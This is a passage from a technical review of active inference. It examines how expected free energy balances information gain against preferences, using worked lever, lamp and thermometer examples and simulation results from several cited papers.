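The free energy of the expected future is the average divergence between the outcomes that each hidden state would produce and the outcomes the agent prefers, minus information gain, which G also subtracts. Unlike G, it reduces to variational free energy once the outcome is known, so the agent can use one objective for both perception and planning. "Whence the Expected Free Energy?" therefore suggests that one could argue that the free energy principle requires it. Because the information term is identical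 in both quantities, agents that minimise the new one are expected in the paper to explore in the same way as agents that minimise G.

The expectation is wrong when the biased model contains the agent's own later belief, as it normally does for G. The beliefs about hidden states then cancel, leaving KL( q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o) ), which is the risk. Schneider makes the same calculation and suspects that the objective may not seek information. At c = 0.5 the risk is 0.636 nats for the lever and 0.843 for the lamp, so an agent that minimises only risk pulls the lever, whereas an agent that minimises G reads the lamp. The risk-minimising agent reads the lamp only if c is below about 0.24, compared with 0.866 for G. It would also score a lamp that flickered left and right at random the same as a working one, because risk depends only on how often each outcome occurs. The random lamp has no information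 gain, but the other term in its risk is lower by the same 0.693 nats.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, turned the idea into a general contrast between two kinds of objective. An evidence objective maximises the expected log probability of outcomes under the preference distribution. A divergence objective instead makes the forecast distribution of outcomes match the preference distribution. The two differ by the entropy of the forecast outcomes:

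KL( q(o|π) ‖ p̃(o) ) = − E( ln p̃(o) ) − H( q(o|π) ).

An agent with a divergence objective tries to get what it prefers while keeping its future as varied as it can. In a numerical example, the preference distribution had two peaks, centred on 1 and 4. The evidence objective produced a forecast with one sharp spike at the distribution's highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost exactly. By this classification, control as inference, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, has an evidence objective, which explains why those methods explore only by acting at random.

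Information gain enters a divergence objective through the entropy of forecast outcomes, which equals information gain plus ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues infer that an agent which maximises this entropy will seek information. But it can raise the entropy just as well by seeking ambiguity, as in the flickering lamp example. Whether the agent learns from the varied outcomes it seeks therefore depends on what produces the variety in its environment.

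G does not fit neatly into either class. According to the 2021 paper, G is an upper bound on the divergence objective only when the information gain exceeds the entropy of the outcomes. The paper's equation implies the reverse, that the information gain must not exceed the entropy. This condition always holds with discrete outcomes and exact inference. G is then an upper bound on the divergence because it equals risk plus ambiguity, and ambiguity is never negative.

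This gives defenders of G a better answer than any bound on surprise does. An agent that minimises G minimises an upper bound on the mismatch between its forecast and its preferences. But this doesn't explain why an agent should match its preferences instead of maximising them, or why it should minimise the bound when it could calculate the mismatch directly. The choice between the bound and the mismatch matters because the lamp scores better than the lever at c = 0.5 only when ambiguity is included.

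Millidge and colleagues cite probability matching as behavioural support. When one option pays 90 per cent of the time and another pays 10 per cent of the time, people often choose the worse option in about a tenth of trials, although they would earn more by always choosing the better one. They present this as a natural result of a divergence objective, but the prediction depends heavily on the agent's preferences. An agent that chooses the better option nine times in ten is paid 82 per cent of the time. If it cares only about whether it is paid, this is the best match only when its preference distribution gives payment a probability of 0.82. With a probability of 0.9 or more, the same agent would always choose the better option. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that experiments still have to establish whether people follow either kind of objective.

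### The belief that changes with the policy

Schneider also disputes the step that makes information gain appear in G. The definition of G contains the biased model p̃(o, s), which implies a belief p̃(s|o) about hidden states after each outcome. The usual derivation replaces this belief with q(s|o, π), the belief the agent would hold after following the policy, on the grounds that a good approximate belief is close to the correct one.

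The replacement can introduce a difference that better inference can't remove, because a belief after an observation depends on the belief before it. In the biased model, the earlier belief describes where an agent would be if it had achieved its aims, whereas the agent's own earlier belief describes where this policy leads. For example, someone who prefers a warm house may be thinking of leaving the heating off. If an unreliable thermometer then reads "warm", the biased model implies that the house is almost certainly warm, while the forecast for this policy gives good reason to doubt it. Schneider proves that, where the biased model rules out no state, the two resulting beliefs agree for every outcome only if the policy leads to exactly the preferred distribution of states.

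Without the replacement, and with the same likelihood in the biased model as in the true one, G becomes

G(π) = KL( q(s|π) ‖ p̃(s) ) + E( H( p(o|s) ) ),

which is risk over states plus ambiguity. The usual version with information gain is lower than this by the average divergence between the two beliefs, and may rank policies differently. The same divergence is also the approximation error in the earlier bound. If it exceeds the information gain, the exact G is an upper bound on surprise, so the exception that Millidge and colleagues expected to be rare may be common once preferences concern states.

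Schneider tests the difference on a simulated mouse. The mouse can stay where it is or move to a place that has a 50 per cent chance of containing a trap. Moving carries a 20 per cent risk of death if the trap is there and 1 per cent if it isn't, while staying always carries a 1 per cent risk. Moving also shows the mouse, with 99 per cent accuracy, whether there is a trap. The mouse wants only to stay alive, and it chooses only once, so it can't use what it learns. The usual G is 1.50 for staying and 1.29 for moving, so with a policy precision of 1 the mouse moves 55 per cent of the time. The exact G is 1.53 for staying and 23.88 for moving, so the mouse almost always stays.

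The result depends on the particular preferences given to the mouse. The mouse prefers to survive 99 per cent of the time, which is the best rate any state allows, and has no preference about seeing a trap. The only preferences over states that produce these figures give the second place a probability of zero, whether or not it contains a trap. The score for moving is therefore enormous because the preferences rule out being there, and this would hide any curiosity the exact G might produce. Schneider warns against generalising from the example.

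A cleaner test compares an accurate thermometer with one that is stuck on "warm". Neither is ambiguous, since the true state fixes what each will show. If the agent is indifferent about which one it consults, the exact G is the same for both, although only the accurate one is informative. The exact G favours an accurate thermometer over an erratic one because it penalises noise. Avoiding noise sometimes leads the agent to information, but the exact G does not reward information itself.

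A defender can avoid the disputed replacement by building the biased model directly from p̃(o) and q(s|o, π). Information gain then follows without approximation, but only because the modeller has chosen a definition that contains it. The biased model also changes with every policy the agent considers, so the agent is no longer trying to avoid surprise under one fixed model. Other researchers have tried to keep a standard free energy and add epistemic priors to the model.

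Schneider argues that even if one accepts the information term, it does not settle the balance between exploration and exploitation in practice. If the preferences are a normal distribution around a target, the pragmatic term is the squared distance from the target divided by twice the variance, so the modeller sets the target's weight by choosing the distribution's width. With a narrow distribution the agent hardly explores, and with a wide one it may keep exploring after it has learned the task. Errors in estimating information gain may keep the information term from falling to zero.

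Schneider still uses the information term to control simulated robots that manipulate objects. The thesis concludes that the term helps when rewards are sparse, because agents with it solved tasks on which agents without directed exploration failed.

### Four formulas and two kinds of preference

The difference between preferring outcomes and preferring states is also the source of what Champion and colleagues call the unification problem, which is to find one definition of G from which all four formulas in the literature follow:

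- risk over outcomes plus ambiguity
- information gain and pragmatic value, both with a minus sign
- risk over states plus ambiguity
- expected energy minus the entropy of the forecast states, where expected energy is the average of −ln p̃(o, s)

They assume that the forecast and the preferences, which they call the target, have the same likelihood, so a given state produces the same observations in the desired future as in the predicted one. The first two formulas are then equal, and so are the last two. The second pair is never smaller than the first, and exceeds it by the average divergence between the forecast and target beliefs after an outcome.

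This leaves a choice between two definitions of G. The 2022 textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derives the first, risk over states plus ambiguity, from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states at some future time. Under this definition, the formula with information gain and pragmatic value gives only a lower bound on G, and minimising that bound does not guarantee that G falls. If G is instead risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, it does reward information gain, because the formula with information gain equals G exactly, and the other two formulas are upper bounds. But Champion and colleagues found no rigorous derivation of this second definition from first principles, only its intuitive appeal.

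The shared likelihood creates a further difficulty, because it restricts what the agent may prefer. Suppose a room is either warm or cold, and a thermometer gives the right reading six times in ten. A modeller wants the agent to prefer the reading "warm" with a probability of 0.8. If x is the preferred probability of a warm room, the two preferences agree only when

0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8,

which gives x = 2. No probability can be 2, so no preference over states fits. Even a room that was always warm would produce the reading "warm" only 60 per cent of the time. With this thermometer, the agent can consistently prefer that reading with any probability between 0.4 and 0.6 and no other. Champion and colleagues use these same figures in abstract form and prove the general rule: a preference over outcomes is valid only if it is a weighted average of the outcome distributions that the states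 produce.

The restriction limits the preference scale, which affects the balance between exploration and exploitation. For the thermometer, the log preference for "warm" over "cold" can't exceed ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405 nats. A thermometer that was right nine times in ten would raise the limit to 2.197 nats. If an agent's preferences over states and outcomes must be compatible, the reliability of its sensor limits how strongly it can prefer a reading.

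The two formulas still differ when the preferences over states and outcomes are compatible. Suppose an agent assigns a preferred probability of 0.78 to the room being warm, which implies a preferred probability of 0.556 for the reading "warm". It can turn on the heating, which makes the room certainly warm, or leave it off, which makes warm and cold equally likely. Risk over states is 0.248 nats with the heating on and 0.188 with it off. Risk over outcomes is 0.004 nats with it on and 0.006 with it off. Ambiguity is the same in both cases. An agent that minimises risk over states plus ambiguity therefore leaves the heating off, while one with the same model and preferences that minimises risk over outcomes plus ambiguity turns it on. Champion and colleagues left open whether the two definitions lead to different behaviour, as they do in this case.

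A modeller can still build a workable active inference planner by stating preferences only over outcomes, or only over states, and using the matching formula. The conflict arises when someone needs both kinds of preference, or uses a proof about one formula to justify the other. Preferences over states are safer because they are always valid, but they are hard to specify when a neural network has learned the states and nobody can say what each one means.

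The founders answer that the four formulas coincide when there is no noise. If each state produces a distinct observation, preferring a state is the same as preferring its observation, and ambiguity is zero. Champion and colleagues point out that this leaves the relation between the formulas unsettled when observations are uncertain, which is when an agent can gain from seeking clearer ones. Friston and colleagues concede that the ambiguity term is redundant in a system without noise, but they keep it in applications so that the agent will seek out unambiguous situations, as a noise-free system would.

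## The case that added priors close the gap

Millidge and colleagues kept the generative model and asked which free energy an agent should use for the future. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology instead keep variational free energy as the only objective and change the model, adding factors they call epistemic priors that make informative policies more probable. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, April 2025) presented the idea as a theorem without simulations. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) revised the paper under the same title and tested the method on three tasks.

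### Three factors and the terms they produce

The proposal uses preferences over states, p̃(s). With θ for the parameters, and s and o for whole sequences of future states and observations, expected free energy (G) is risk over states plus ambiguity, minus the information gained about the parameters:

G(π) = KL( q(s|π) ‖ p̃(s) ) + E( H( q(o|s, θ) ) ) − E( KL( q(θ|o, s) ‖ q(θ|s) ) ).

"Parameter" here includes anything that stays the same throughout an episode, such as which arm of a maze holds the reward.

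The agent's ordinary model p(o, s, θ, π) predicts what will happen. The researchers multiply it by the preferences and by three epistemic priors, written e here (the sign ∝ means "proportional to"):

e(π) ∝ exp( H( q(s|π) ) )

e(s) ∝ exp( −E( H( q(o|s, θ) ) ) )

e(o, s) ∝ exp( KL( q(θ|o, s) ‖ q(θ|s) ) )

The prior on policies favours policies that keep many future states open. The prior on states favours states with predictable observations, and the joint prior on observations and states favours pairs that would change the agent's beliefs about the parameters.

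Proposition 1 in the revised paper assumes that observations and parameters depend on the policy only through the states. The variational free energy of the enlarged model is then

F = E( G(π) ) + KL( q(o, s, θ, π) ‖ p(o, s, θ, π) ) + constant.

To see why, recall that F is the average of ln q minus the logarithm of every factor in the model. Each factor therefore contributes its own term:

- The ordinary model, taken together with ln q, gives the divergence at the end, which the researchers call complexity.
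- The preferences contribute the average of −ln p̃(s), and e(π) subtracts the entropy of the forecast states. Together they make the risk.
- e(s) contributes the ambiguity.
- e(o, s) contributes the information gain with a minus sign.

The last three add up to the average of G. Minimising F then gives each policy a probability proportional to p(π) exp(−G(π) − C(π)), where C is the complexity of the forecast under that policy. If the forecast agrees with the ordinary model, C is zero and the result is the standard rule with a policy precision of 1.

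De Vries and colleagues note that similar arguments work for preferences over outcomes, the kind used in the lever and lamp example. In that case the model needs only one extra factor, the exponential of a policy's information gain. This factor is 2 for the lamp, since e^0.693 = 2, and 1 for the lever, so the enlarged model makes reading the lamp twice as probable as pulling the lever before it accounts for preferences. At c = 0.5 the agent reads the lamp 57 per cent of the time, as it did when it used G directly.

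The constant in Proposition 1 changes with the forecasts q(s|π), although Nuijten and colleagues treat it as a term that cannot move the minimum. A proper prior sums to one, so e(π) must be divided by its sum over all policies. That sum contains the forecasts, and its logarithm stays in F. The decomposition is exact if the forecasts stay fixed, or if the factors are left unnormalised, in which case they are not probability distributions.

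### What the revision repaired

The April 2025 version measured ambiguity by the entropy of q(o|s), which includes uncertainty caused by not knowing the parameters. Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), in *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, then found that the original priors on states and on observations contribute the same terms with opposite signs, so the state prior cancels out, and wrote that this called for a revision. The revised version uses the entropy of q(o|s, θ) instead, which is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the parameters.

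The lamp example shows the difference between the two versions. Let θ be the box that holds the reward. An agent at the lamp does not know whether it will show left or right, so the April version assigns it an ambiguity of 0.693 nats. The reading would also provide 0.693 nats of information, and the two cancel. A lamp stuck on "left" has no ambiguity and provides no information, so the April version gives it the same score as a working lamp. In the revised version, the working lamp has no ambiguity, because its reading is certain once θ is known, and its information counts in full. The April theorem's algebra was correct, but its G gave no net reward for learning about parameters.

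### Three tasks, with and without the priors

Nuijten and colleagues compared three agents that minimise a free energy. The first had the epistemic priors, the second had only preferences, and the third had preferences and a "planning correction" that penalises uncertainty about the next action. On the two smaller tasks, they also ran standard active inference, which scores fixed sequences of actions by G, and Sophisticated Inference, a tree search in which the agent anticipates how its own beliefs will change.

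The T-maze has a start, a junction, two arms and a cue below the junction that reveals which arm is rewarded. The agent plans four moves ahead, with a log preference of 2 for ending in the rewarded arm.

The Reactivity Maze adds chance to the agent's moves among five locations. A knob sets how reliably the agent moves. At the top setting every move succeeds, while at lower settings the agent may fall into a safe sink that it cannot leave. With the knob at the top, the reward is 1 for ending at the correct goal and −1 for ending at a wrong location. The reward for ending in the sink is 0.33. A cue reveals the correct goal, but leaving the cue puts the agent at a random location, so the best next move depends on where it lands. The model also makes visiting the cue less probable by a factor of 1.2, a penalty of 0.18 nats.

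In MiniGrid DoorKey-8x8, the agent sees only the nine squares around it and must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 35 moves. Each agent played 200 maze episodes and 100 DoorKey episodes.

| | T-maze: success | T-maze: cue visited | Reactivity Maze: mean reward | Reactivity Maze: cue visited | DoorKey: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 89% |
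| Preferences only | 48% | 0% | 0.33 | 0% | 4% |
| Planning correction, no epistemic priors | 52% | 0% | 0.18 | 0% | 89% |
| Sophisticated Inference | 100% | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | not run |
| Standard active inference | 100% | 100% | 0.56 | 66% | not run |

Without the epistemic priors, the agent never visited a cue. Standard active inference also did worse in the Reactivity Maze, because it scores fixed sequences of actions, which undervalues a cue whose use depends on where the agent lands next. The agent with epistemic priors forms beliefs about which action to take in each state, so it can account for how it will react later.

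Nuijten and colleagues conclude that the priors are necessary and sufficient for gathering information. The T-maze results support sufficiency, but they support necessity only for planners that, like the agents tested without the priors, cannot plan to base a later move on what the cue shows. A planner that could do this would visit the cue to collect more reward, even if it placed no separate value on information.

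In DoorKey, the priors and the planning correction each raised success from 4 to 89 per cent, though the agent with the priors took slightly longer, averaging 30.7 moves against 27.3 for the agent with the correction. The researchers explain that the agent discovers the key and the door as it moves around, so there is no separate cue to seek out. Their method did, however, run on a state space too large for the two standard active inference programs.

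The agent's curiosity also depended on how long the optimiser ran. In the T-maze, F had almost levelled off after 500 optimisation steps, but the agent needed about 1,500 to succeed every time. Over that period, the probability it gave to heading for the cue rose from about 0.05 to 0.41, so stopping early would have produced a less curious agent with the same priors.

### A correction for planning

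An agent that adjusts all its beliefs to minimise F can lower F by expecting good luck. Researchers call this optimistic inference. Without epistemic priors, the forecast that minimises F for the lever at c = 0.5 gives reward a probability of 0.8e^c / (0.8e^c + 0.2) = 0.87, although the true probability is only 0.8. At c = 5, the forecast rises to 0.998.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed the planning correction in 2024 as a remedy. It adds to F the entropy of each action a given the preceding state s′, H(q(a|s′)). In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues show that the epistemic priors amount to further entropy terms, and argue that proper planning by G needs both these terms and the planning correction. For a single choice involving the lever, the correction cancels the reduction in F from choosing at random but leaves the forecast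 at 87 per cent. Minimising the corrected F is equivalent to maximising expected reward only if the forecast also agrees with the ordinary model.

The same paper tested the combination on three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes each. In RockSample, an agent can leave for a reward of 1, or first check whether rocks are good or bad and sample them. The full agent checked the rocks and earned 4.01 on average, while all the other agents went straight to the exit. One of them used the earlier method from *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization* (2025), which treats the priors as separate factors, recomputes them between rounds of inference and has no prior for learning parameters. This method matched the full agent on Frozen Lake, with about 96 per cent success, because a scan there makes all later observations clearer. A check in RockSample affects only one observation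 and is useful only for what it reveals about a rock.

### Learning the model while planning

In all these tasks the parameter takes one of a finite set of known values. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, October 2026) extended the method to an agent that learns the probabilities in its model by counting what it has seen.

The usual shortcut for such learning treats beliefs about the parameters θ as independent of beliefs about states and observations. An imagined observation then cannot change the belief about θ, so the information gain is always zero and the agent has no reason to learn. Waldeck solves this by giving each planned step its own copy of the current belief about θ and adding one count to that copy for an imagined observation.

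No information passes between the copies, so the agent does not expect to know more at the second step than at the first. If it planned two pulls of the lever with unknown payout, it would count 0.193 nats for each, although the second would add only 0.137 (an approximation in Waldeck's method changes the exact figures). Replanning after each real observation limits the error.

Including the planning correction, Waldeck's objective adds the following to the free energy of the model with preferences at each step:

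H(o|s) − 2 I(obs) − I(trans) − H(s|s′, a) + H(a|s′).

Here I(obs) is the information gained about the context and the observation probabilities, and I(trans) is the information gained about the transition probabilities. I(obs) has a factor of two because two different priors each contribute it once. The ambiguity prior contributes it because ambiguity with known parameters equals H(o|s) minus I(obs), and the prior on observations and states contributes it again. I(trans) appears only once because there is no ambiguity prior for transitions.

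Waldeck tested the method in two mazes. In the first, a short route leads through fog, where observations are unreliable, and a longer one lets the agent identify every location. The full agent had to learn which observations were reliable, and reached the goal in 96 of 100 episodes on average. An agent with only preferences and the planning correction reached it in 81. When Waldeck removed the information gain but kept the ambiguity penalty, the agent never reached the goal, and bumped into the wall beside the start in every episode. It treated every unvisited location as maximally ambiguous, at 3.2 nats a step, and had no reward for learning whether that was true.

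The second maze, where the agent had to learn how its moves worked, is less informative about curiosity. The full agent took a safe detour through unfamiliar doors in all 300 episodes, while the agent with only preferences and the planning correction took a route that worked half the time. But removing the information gain changed nothing, because the term −H(s|s′, a) already drew the agent towards doors whose effects it could not predict. Waldeck adds that the method has an advantage only if the agent can survive exploring, the unknown region is small enough for curiosity to run out, and knowing the model changes the best route.

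### Why this is a construction

In ordinary inference, the agent starts with a prior that stays fixed while it works out what to believe. The epistemic priors can change during inference because each contains q, the belief that inference is supposed to find. When the agent revises its belief about where a policy leads, it also changes e(π), and therefore the model it uses to evaluate that belief. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that this makes planning a fixed-point problem, in which the agent seeks a belief that is optimal under the priors that belief produces. They regard the dependence as unavoidable because the value of information lies in how observations would change beliefs.

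Epistemic priors make free energy harder to interpret because the quantity that F bounds changes with q. A lower F may therefore partly reflect a change in the model. In some DoorKey conditions, F even rose during optimisation, which Nuijten and colleagues attribute to the epistemic priors reshaping the agent's behaviour. Waldeck writes that G is not a variational free energy "against any fixed model", and rebuilds the enlarged model after every real step.

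The added priors also come from G itself. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed them so that F would contain G. The same construction works for any exploration bonus from reinforcement learning. If the model is multiplied by the exponential of the bonus, the agent will earn the bonus by minimising variational free energy. This method could even give an agent an arbitrary preference, such as a liking for red doors. The fact that G fits into a free energy is therefore weak evidence that surprise minimisation requires it.

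The construction also leaves the weight of information open. Raise each epistemic prior to a power k. Its logarithm is then k times as large, and the same proof gives a free energy that contains

G_k(π) = −E( ln p̃(s) ) + k × ( ambiguity − H( q(s|π) ) − information gain ).

At k = 1 this is G, and at k = 0 only the preferences are left. Any other k gives an equally valid decomposition, with every informational term multiplied by k. For the lamp, the factor of 2 becomes 2^k, and the agent compares 0.8c with 0.693k. At c = 0.5, it favours the lamp if k is above 0.577 and the lever if k is below 0.577. When the preferences are over outcomes, k has the same effect as the curiosity coefficient β.

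Choosing k = 1 because only that value reproduces G takes the weights in G for granted, and those weights are what needs justifying. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues come close to conceding the general point when they call the entropy correction a modelling choice and place everything specific to active inference in that choice.

### One procedure for perception, learning and planning

The researchers' best answer is that the construction brings planning under the same procedure as perception and learning. According to the free energy principle, all of an agent's processing should come from minimising variational free energy. Earlier active inference agents instead chose their policies with a separate algorithm, such as a hand-written tree search, which de Vries and colleagues think does not fit the principle. An earlier proposal from the same group used one objective for the present and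 a modified one for the future, so programmers needed two sets of computations for every part of the model.

A single procedure has practical advantages. The agent can spread the work over small local computations, stop at any time with a usable plan, and compute more when it has the resources. It can also use approximations that statisticians developed for other problems. In the T-maze, a full table of beliefs needed 180,256 numbers for four moves, and its size grows exponentially with the number of moves. Splitting the beliefs by time step makes the growth linear, which made it possible to run the method on DoorKey.

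The unification is incomplete. In the later papers, the agent learns parameters only from real observations and holds its belief about them fixed while it plans, since it should not learn from imagined observations. The planning correction is another special rule for the future. The combined objective also has terms that oppose each other, so the usual convergence guarantees do not apply, and Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues had to tune the size of the updates by hand for each environment.

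Even a complete unification would only give a reason to include the information term in the model, not to choose any particular value of k.

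## The case that the balance is a number someone must set

Suppose the founders are right that information gain belongs in expected free energy (G) and that a nat of it counts exactly as much as a nat of preference. An agent built on that formula still cannot choose between the lever and the lamp until somebody specifies its preference distribution. The strength of those preferences, the preference scale c, then determines which it chooses. One can therefore accept every derivation of G and still hold that it does not fix the balance, because someone must set c instead of a coefficient on the information term.

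### Raising the preference scale

The agent reads the lamp first only if c is below 0.866, the point at which 0.8c equals the lamp's 0.693 nats of information. At that value of c, the preference distribution makes reward about 2.4 times as probable as a neutral outcome.

| c | Preferred probability of reward, relative to a neutral outcome | G(lever) − G(lamp) | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | Lamp |
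| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.293 | Lamp |
| 0.866 | 2.38 | 0 | Tie |
| 1 | 2.72 | −0.107 | Lever |
| 2 | 7.39 | −0.907 | Lever |
| 4 | 54.6 | −2.507 | Lever |

The lamp, the boxes and the lever's odds are the same in every row. A preference of 2.4 to 1 is also rather weak. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' rat simulations gave a large reward a value of c = 4. At that value, the agent would prefer the lamp to the lever only if the lamp revealed which of at least 25 boxes held the reward, since 0.8c is 3.2 and ln 25 is 3.22.

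An observation with N possible results can provide at most ln N nats of information, but c has no upper limit. A modeller can therefore make the preferences strong enough to outweigh any amount of information, and in the limit only expected reward matters.

### One number in two places

An engineer who finds the agent not curious enough at c = 2 can multiply the information gain by a curiosity coefficient, β. The agent then prefers the lamp when 0.693β is greater than 1.6, so β must be above 2.31. Leaving β at 1 and dividing c by 2.31, to 0.866, gives the same point of indifference.

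This works for any set of policies. Let u(o) be the log preference for an outcome at a scale of 1, so that in the example it is 1 for reward and 0 for everything else. With scale c and coefficient β, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

c E(u) + β × information gain − ln Z(c),

where Z(c) makes the preferred probabilities sum to one. Dividing by β gives

(c/β) E(u) + information gain − ln Z(c)/β.

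An agent with no coefficient and a preference scale of c/β would maximise

(c/β) E(u) + information gain − ln Z(c/β).

The two expressions differ only in the terms with Z, which are the same for every policy of a given length. Multiplying information gain by β therefore ranks the policies in the same order as dividing the preference scale by β. To double the relative weight of information gain without changing the formula for G, a modeller can take the square root of every preferred probability and rescale the results to sum to one.

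The two agents are equivalent only in how they rank policies. Gaps between scores are β times as large when the coefficient is explicit, so the agents choose with the same probabilities only if the policy precision compensates. If an agent has several preferences, β scales them all together and leaves their relative strengths unchanged.

Some engineers who use an explicit coefficient derive it from the preferences. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) starts from a penalty h(o) for each outcome and defines the preference distribution as proportional to exp(−h(o)/β). β is a temperature, so a high value flattens the preferences and a low value concentrates them on the best outcomes. Substituting this distribution into G and multiplying by β makes β the weight on information gain.

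The founders' claim that G gives equal weight to a nat of epistemic value and a nat of pragmatic value is therefore true of the formula, but it restricts behaviour only if something else determines c.

### Whether the preference scale is a fact about the agent

A defender can reply that c describes what the agent wants and is not a tuning parameter. Someone dying of thirst should spend less time exploring than someone who would merely like a drink, and this is not a defect in a theory of curiosity. Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, add that any reward function r can be converted into a preference distribution proportional to exp(r), which puts reward in the same units as information gain.

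However, common units do not determine the scale, as the example of dollars and cents in Da Costa and colleagues' maze showed. The reward functions r and 10r rank all gambles the same way, but exp(10r) gives a far sharper distribution than exp(r).

If c were a fact about what the agent wants, it should affect choices where nothing can be learned. But an agent choosing between two levers with known reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 prefers the first at every positive c, and it likewise prefers the better of any two gambles with known odds. Only choices that trade off reward against information depend on c, and those are the choices c was supposed to explain.

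Choice frequencies do not help either. If the agent chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(−γG), the log odds are 0.3γc for choosing the better lever over the worse one and γ(0.693β − 0.8c) for choosing the lamp over the 0.8 lever. From enough choices, an observer can work out γc and γβ, and hence the ratio c/β, but not c or β individually. The observer can interpret the same choices as showing how much the agent wants reward, by assuming that β is 1, or how curious it is, by assuming that c is 1.

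The defender has a better answer for living things. If an animal's preferences describe the states it characteristically occupies, a biologist could measure them by recording how often it occupies each state. Suppose a creature receives a reward on two of every three steps. If the modeller treats the other three outcomes of the example as distinct and equally common, each has a probability of one ninth. Reward is then six times as probable as each of them, so c is ln 6, or about 1.792, and the creature pulls the lever.

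But the modeller could instead record reward and the lamp's reading as separate observations, and state a preference only about reward. Reward then has a probability of two thirds and its absence one third, so c is ln 2, or 0.693. This makes 0.8c equal to 0.555, and the creature reads the lamp. The measured frequency and the information are the same in both cases, but the modeller's way of dividing up the outcomes has reversed the choice. An artificial agent has no past when it is built, so it lacks even the measured frequency.

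In practice, users of active inference treat the scale as a setting. Gautheron and colleagues used the method to run experiments on people. In one, the program had to find which trivia questions best distinguish participants with a college education from those without, and could ask each of 200 participants only five questions. A result that fitted the pattern (a graduate answering correctly, or a non-graduate answering wrongly) had a log preference of 0.1 and any other result −0.1, so the preference scale was 0.2 nats. In simulations with recorded answers, the method identified the best question up to about three times as often as an even allocation of questions did. The advantage depended on the preferences, and the researchers compared values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. They write that this number "sets the exploration–exploitation tradeoff" and that poor choices can undermine the experiment.

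They also work out, under idealised assumptions, how the scale affects behaviour in the long run. Each option succeeds or fails with an unknown probability, and the agent has a log preference of c for success and 0 for failure. After n trials of an option, another trial provides roughly 1/(2n) nats of information. If an option's success probability is d below that of the best option, the agent gives it up after about 1/(2cd) trials. With d = 0.2, that is 25 trials at c = 0.1 and about eight at c = 0.3.

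From this, Gautheron and colleagues derive bounds on a sensible scale. If the scale is too low, the agent is still exploring when the experiment ends, and if it is too high, the agent never explores. For ten options, 1,000 trials and success rates with a standard deviation of 0.22, their formulas give a lower bound of about 0.01 and an upper bound of about 0.52. The upper bound is 51 times the lower, and this ratio grows as the experiment gets longer. They also suggest that the scale should not much exceed the standard deviation, which would still leave a factor of more than 20 between the lowest and highest sensible values. The bounds depend on the length of the experiment and the spread of the options, neither of which describes what the experimenter wants.

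The value of 0.1 came from *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021). A bandit is a repeated choice between options with unknown chances of reward. The study tested between 10 and 80 options, all but one of which gave a reward half the time, while the remaining one did so slightly more often. Compared with two leading bandit algorithms, active inference was inefficient in the long run when the best option stayed the same, but it did substantially better than both when the best option changed from time to time.

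The limit on trials may explain the first result. The lowest regret achievable in a stable bandit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so a good algorithm never stops checking the other options. An agent with a fixed scale stops checking them after a finite number of trials, and if those trials were unlucky, it can settle permanently on the wrong option. In a changing bandit, old knowledge goes out of date, so the agent always has more to learn.

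### Four ways to write down one goal

Features of a preference distribution other than its scale also affect exploration. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, gave agents the same final goal in four versions. The goal was either hard, with nearly all the preferred probability on one square of a grid, or soft, with the probability spread over several squares according to their distance from the target. Each type was used with and without goal shaping, which gives the agent a different preferred square for every time step and so a route to the target.

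The agent had to get from the top left corner of a three-by-three grid to the bottom right. It could see where it was, but had to learn what its moves did. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six led to the goal. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

With a hard goal and shaping, all ten agents succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. With a soft goal and shaping, they learned more slowly, and some occasionally failed even after the main period of learning ended around episode 17. Agents without shaping learned more slowly still. Their success rate dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60 per cent reaching the goal in most later episodes. Among the agents without shaping, those with soft goals did marginally better than those with hard goals, but ten agents of each kind are too few to draw much from the difference.

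However, the agents with shaping found one route and kept to it, so they learned little about the rest of the grid. The agents without shaping eventually discovered all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a route, but they did not test this.

Some of the exploration came, unexpectedly, from the risk term in G, which this study calculated over states, here the squares of the grid. Suppose a hard goal gives the target a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. A forecast that puts the agent on a wrong square for certain has a risk of 4.61 nats, whereas a forecast spread evenly over all nine squares has a risk of only 1.91. A familiar four-move route that passes through three wrong squares before reaching the target therefore has a total risk of 13.9 nats. A four-move sequence that the agent has hardly tried,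 so that its forecast for every move is spread evenly, has a total risk of only 7.6. On risk alone, the agent prefers the unfamiliar sequence to the one that reaches its goal.

Torresan and colleagues call this an implicit epistemic drive. It acted in addition to the terms that reward learning about parameters, and pushed the agents towards sequences they had seldom tried. Shaping removes it, because a route that matches the preferred square at every step has almost no risk. A coefficient on the learning terms alone would not change this drive. With preferences over states, β and the preference scale are interchangeable only if β also multiplies the entropy in the risk.

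The study supports the view that whoever specifies the preferences also determines the exploration, but it does not isolate the effect of the preference scale, because shaped preferences also indicate which way to go and soft preferences provide hints based on distance. It compares specifying preferences to designing a reward function, with soft goals corresponding to frequent rewards, hard goals to rare ones, and goal shaping to the intermediate rewards that reinforcement learning designers add to guide an agent.

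### Pragmatic curiosity

If somebody has to set the balance anyway, there is something to be said for setting it openly. In the method that Li and colleagues call pragmatic curiosity, an agent chooses what to measure or try next. Each possible query x has the score

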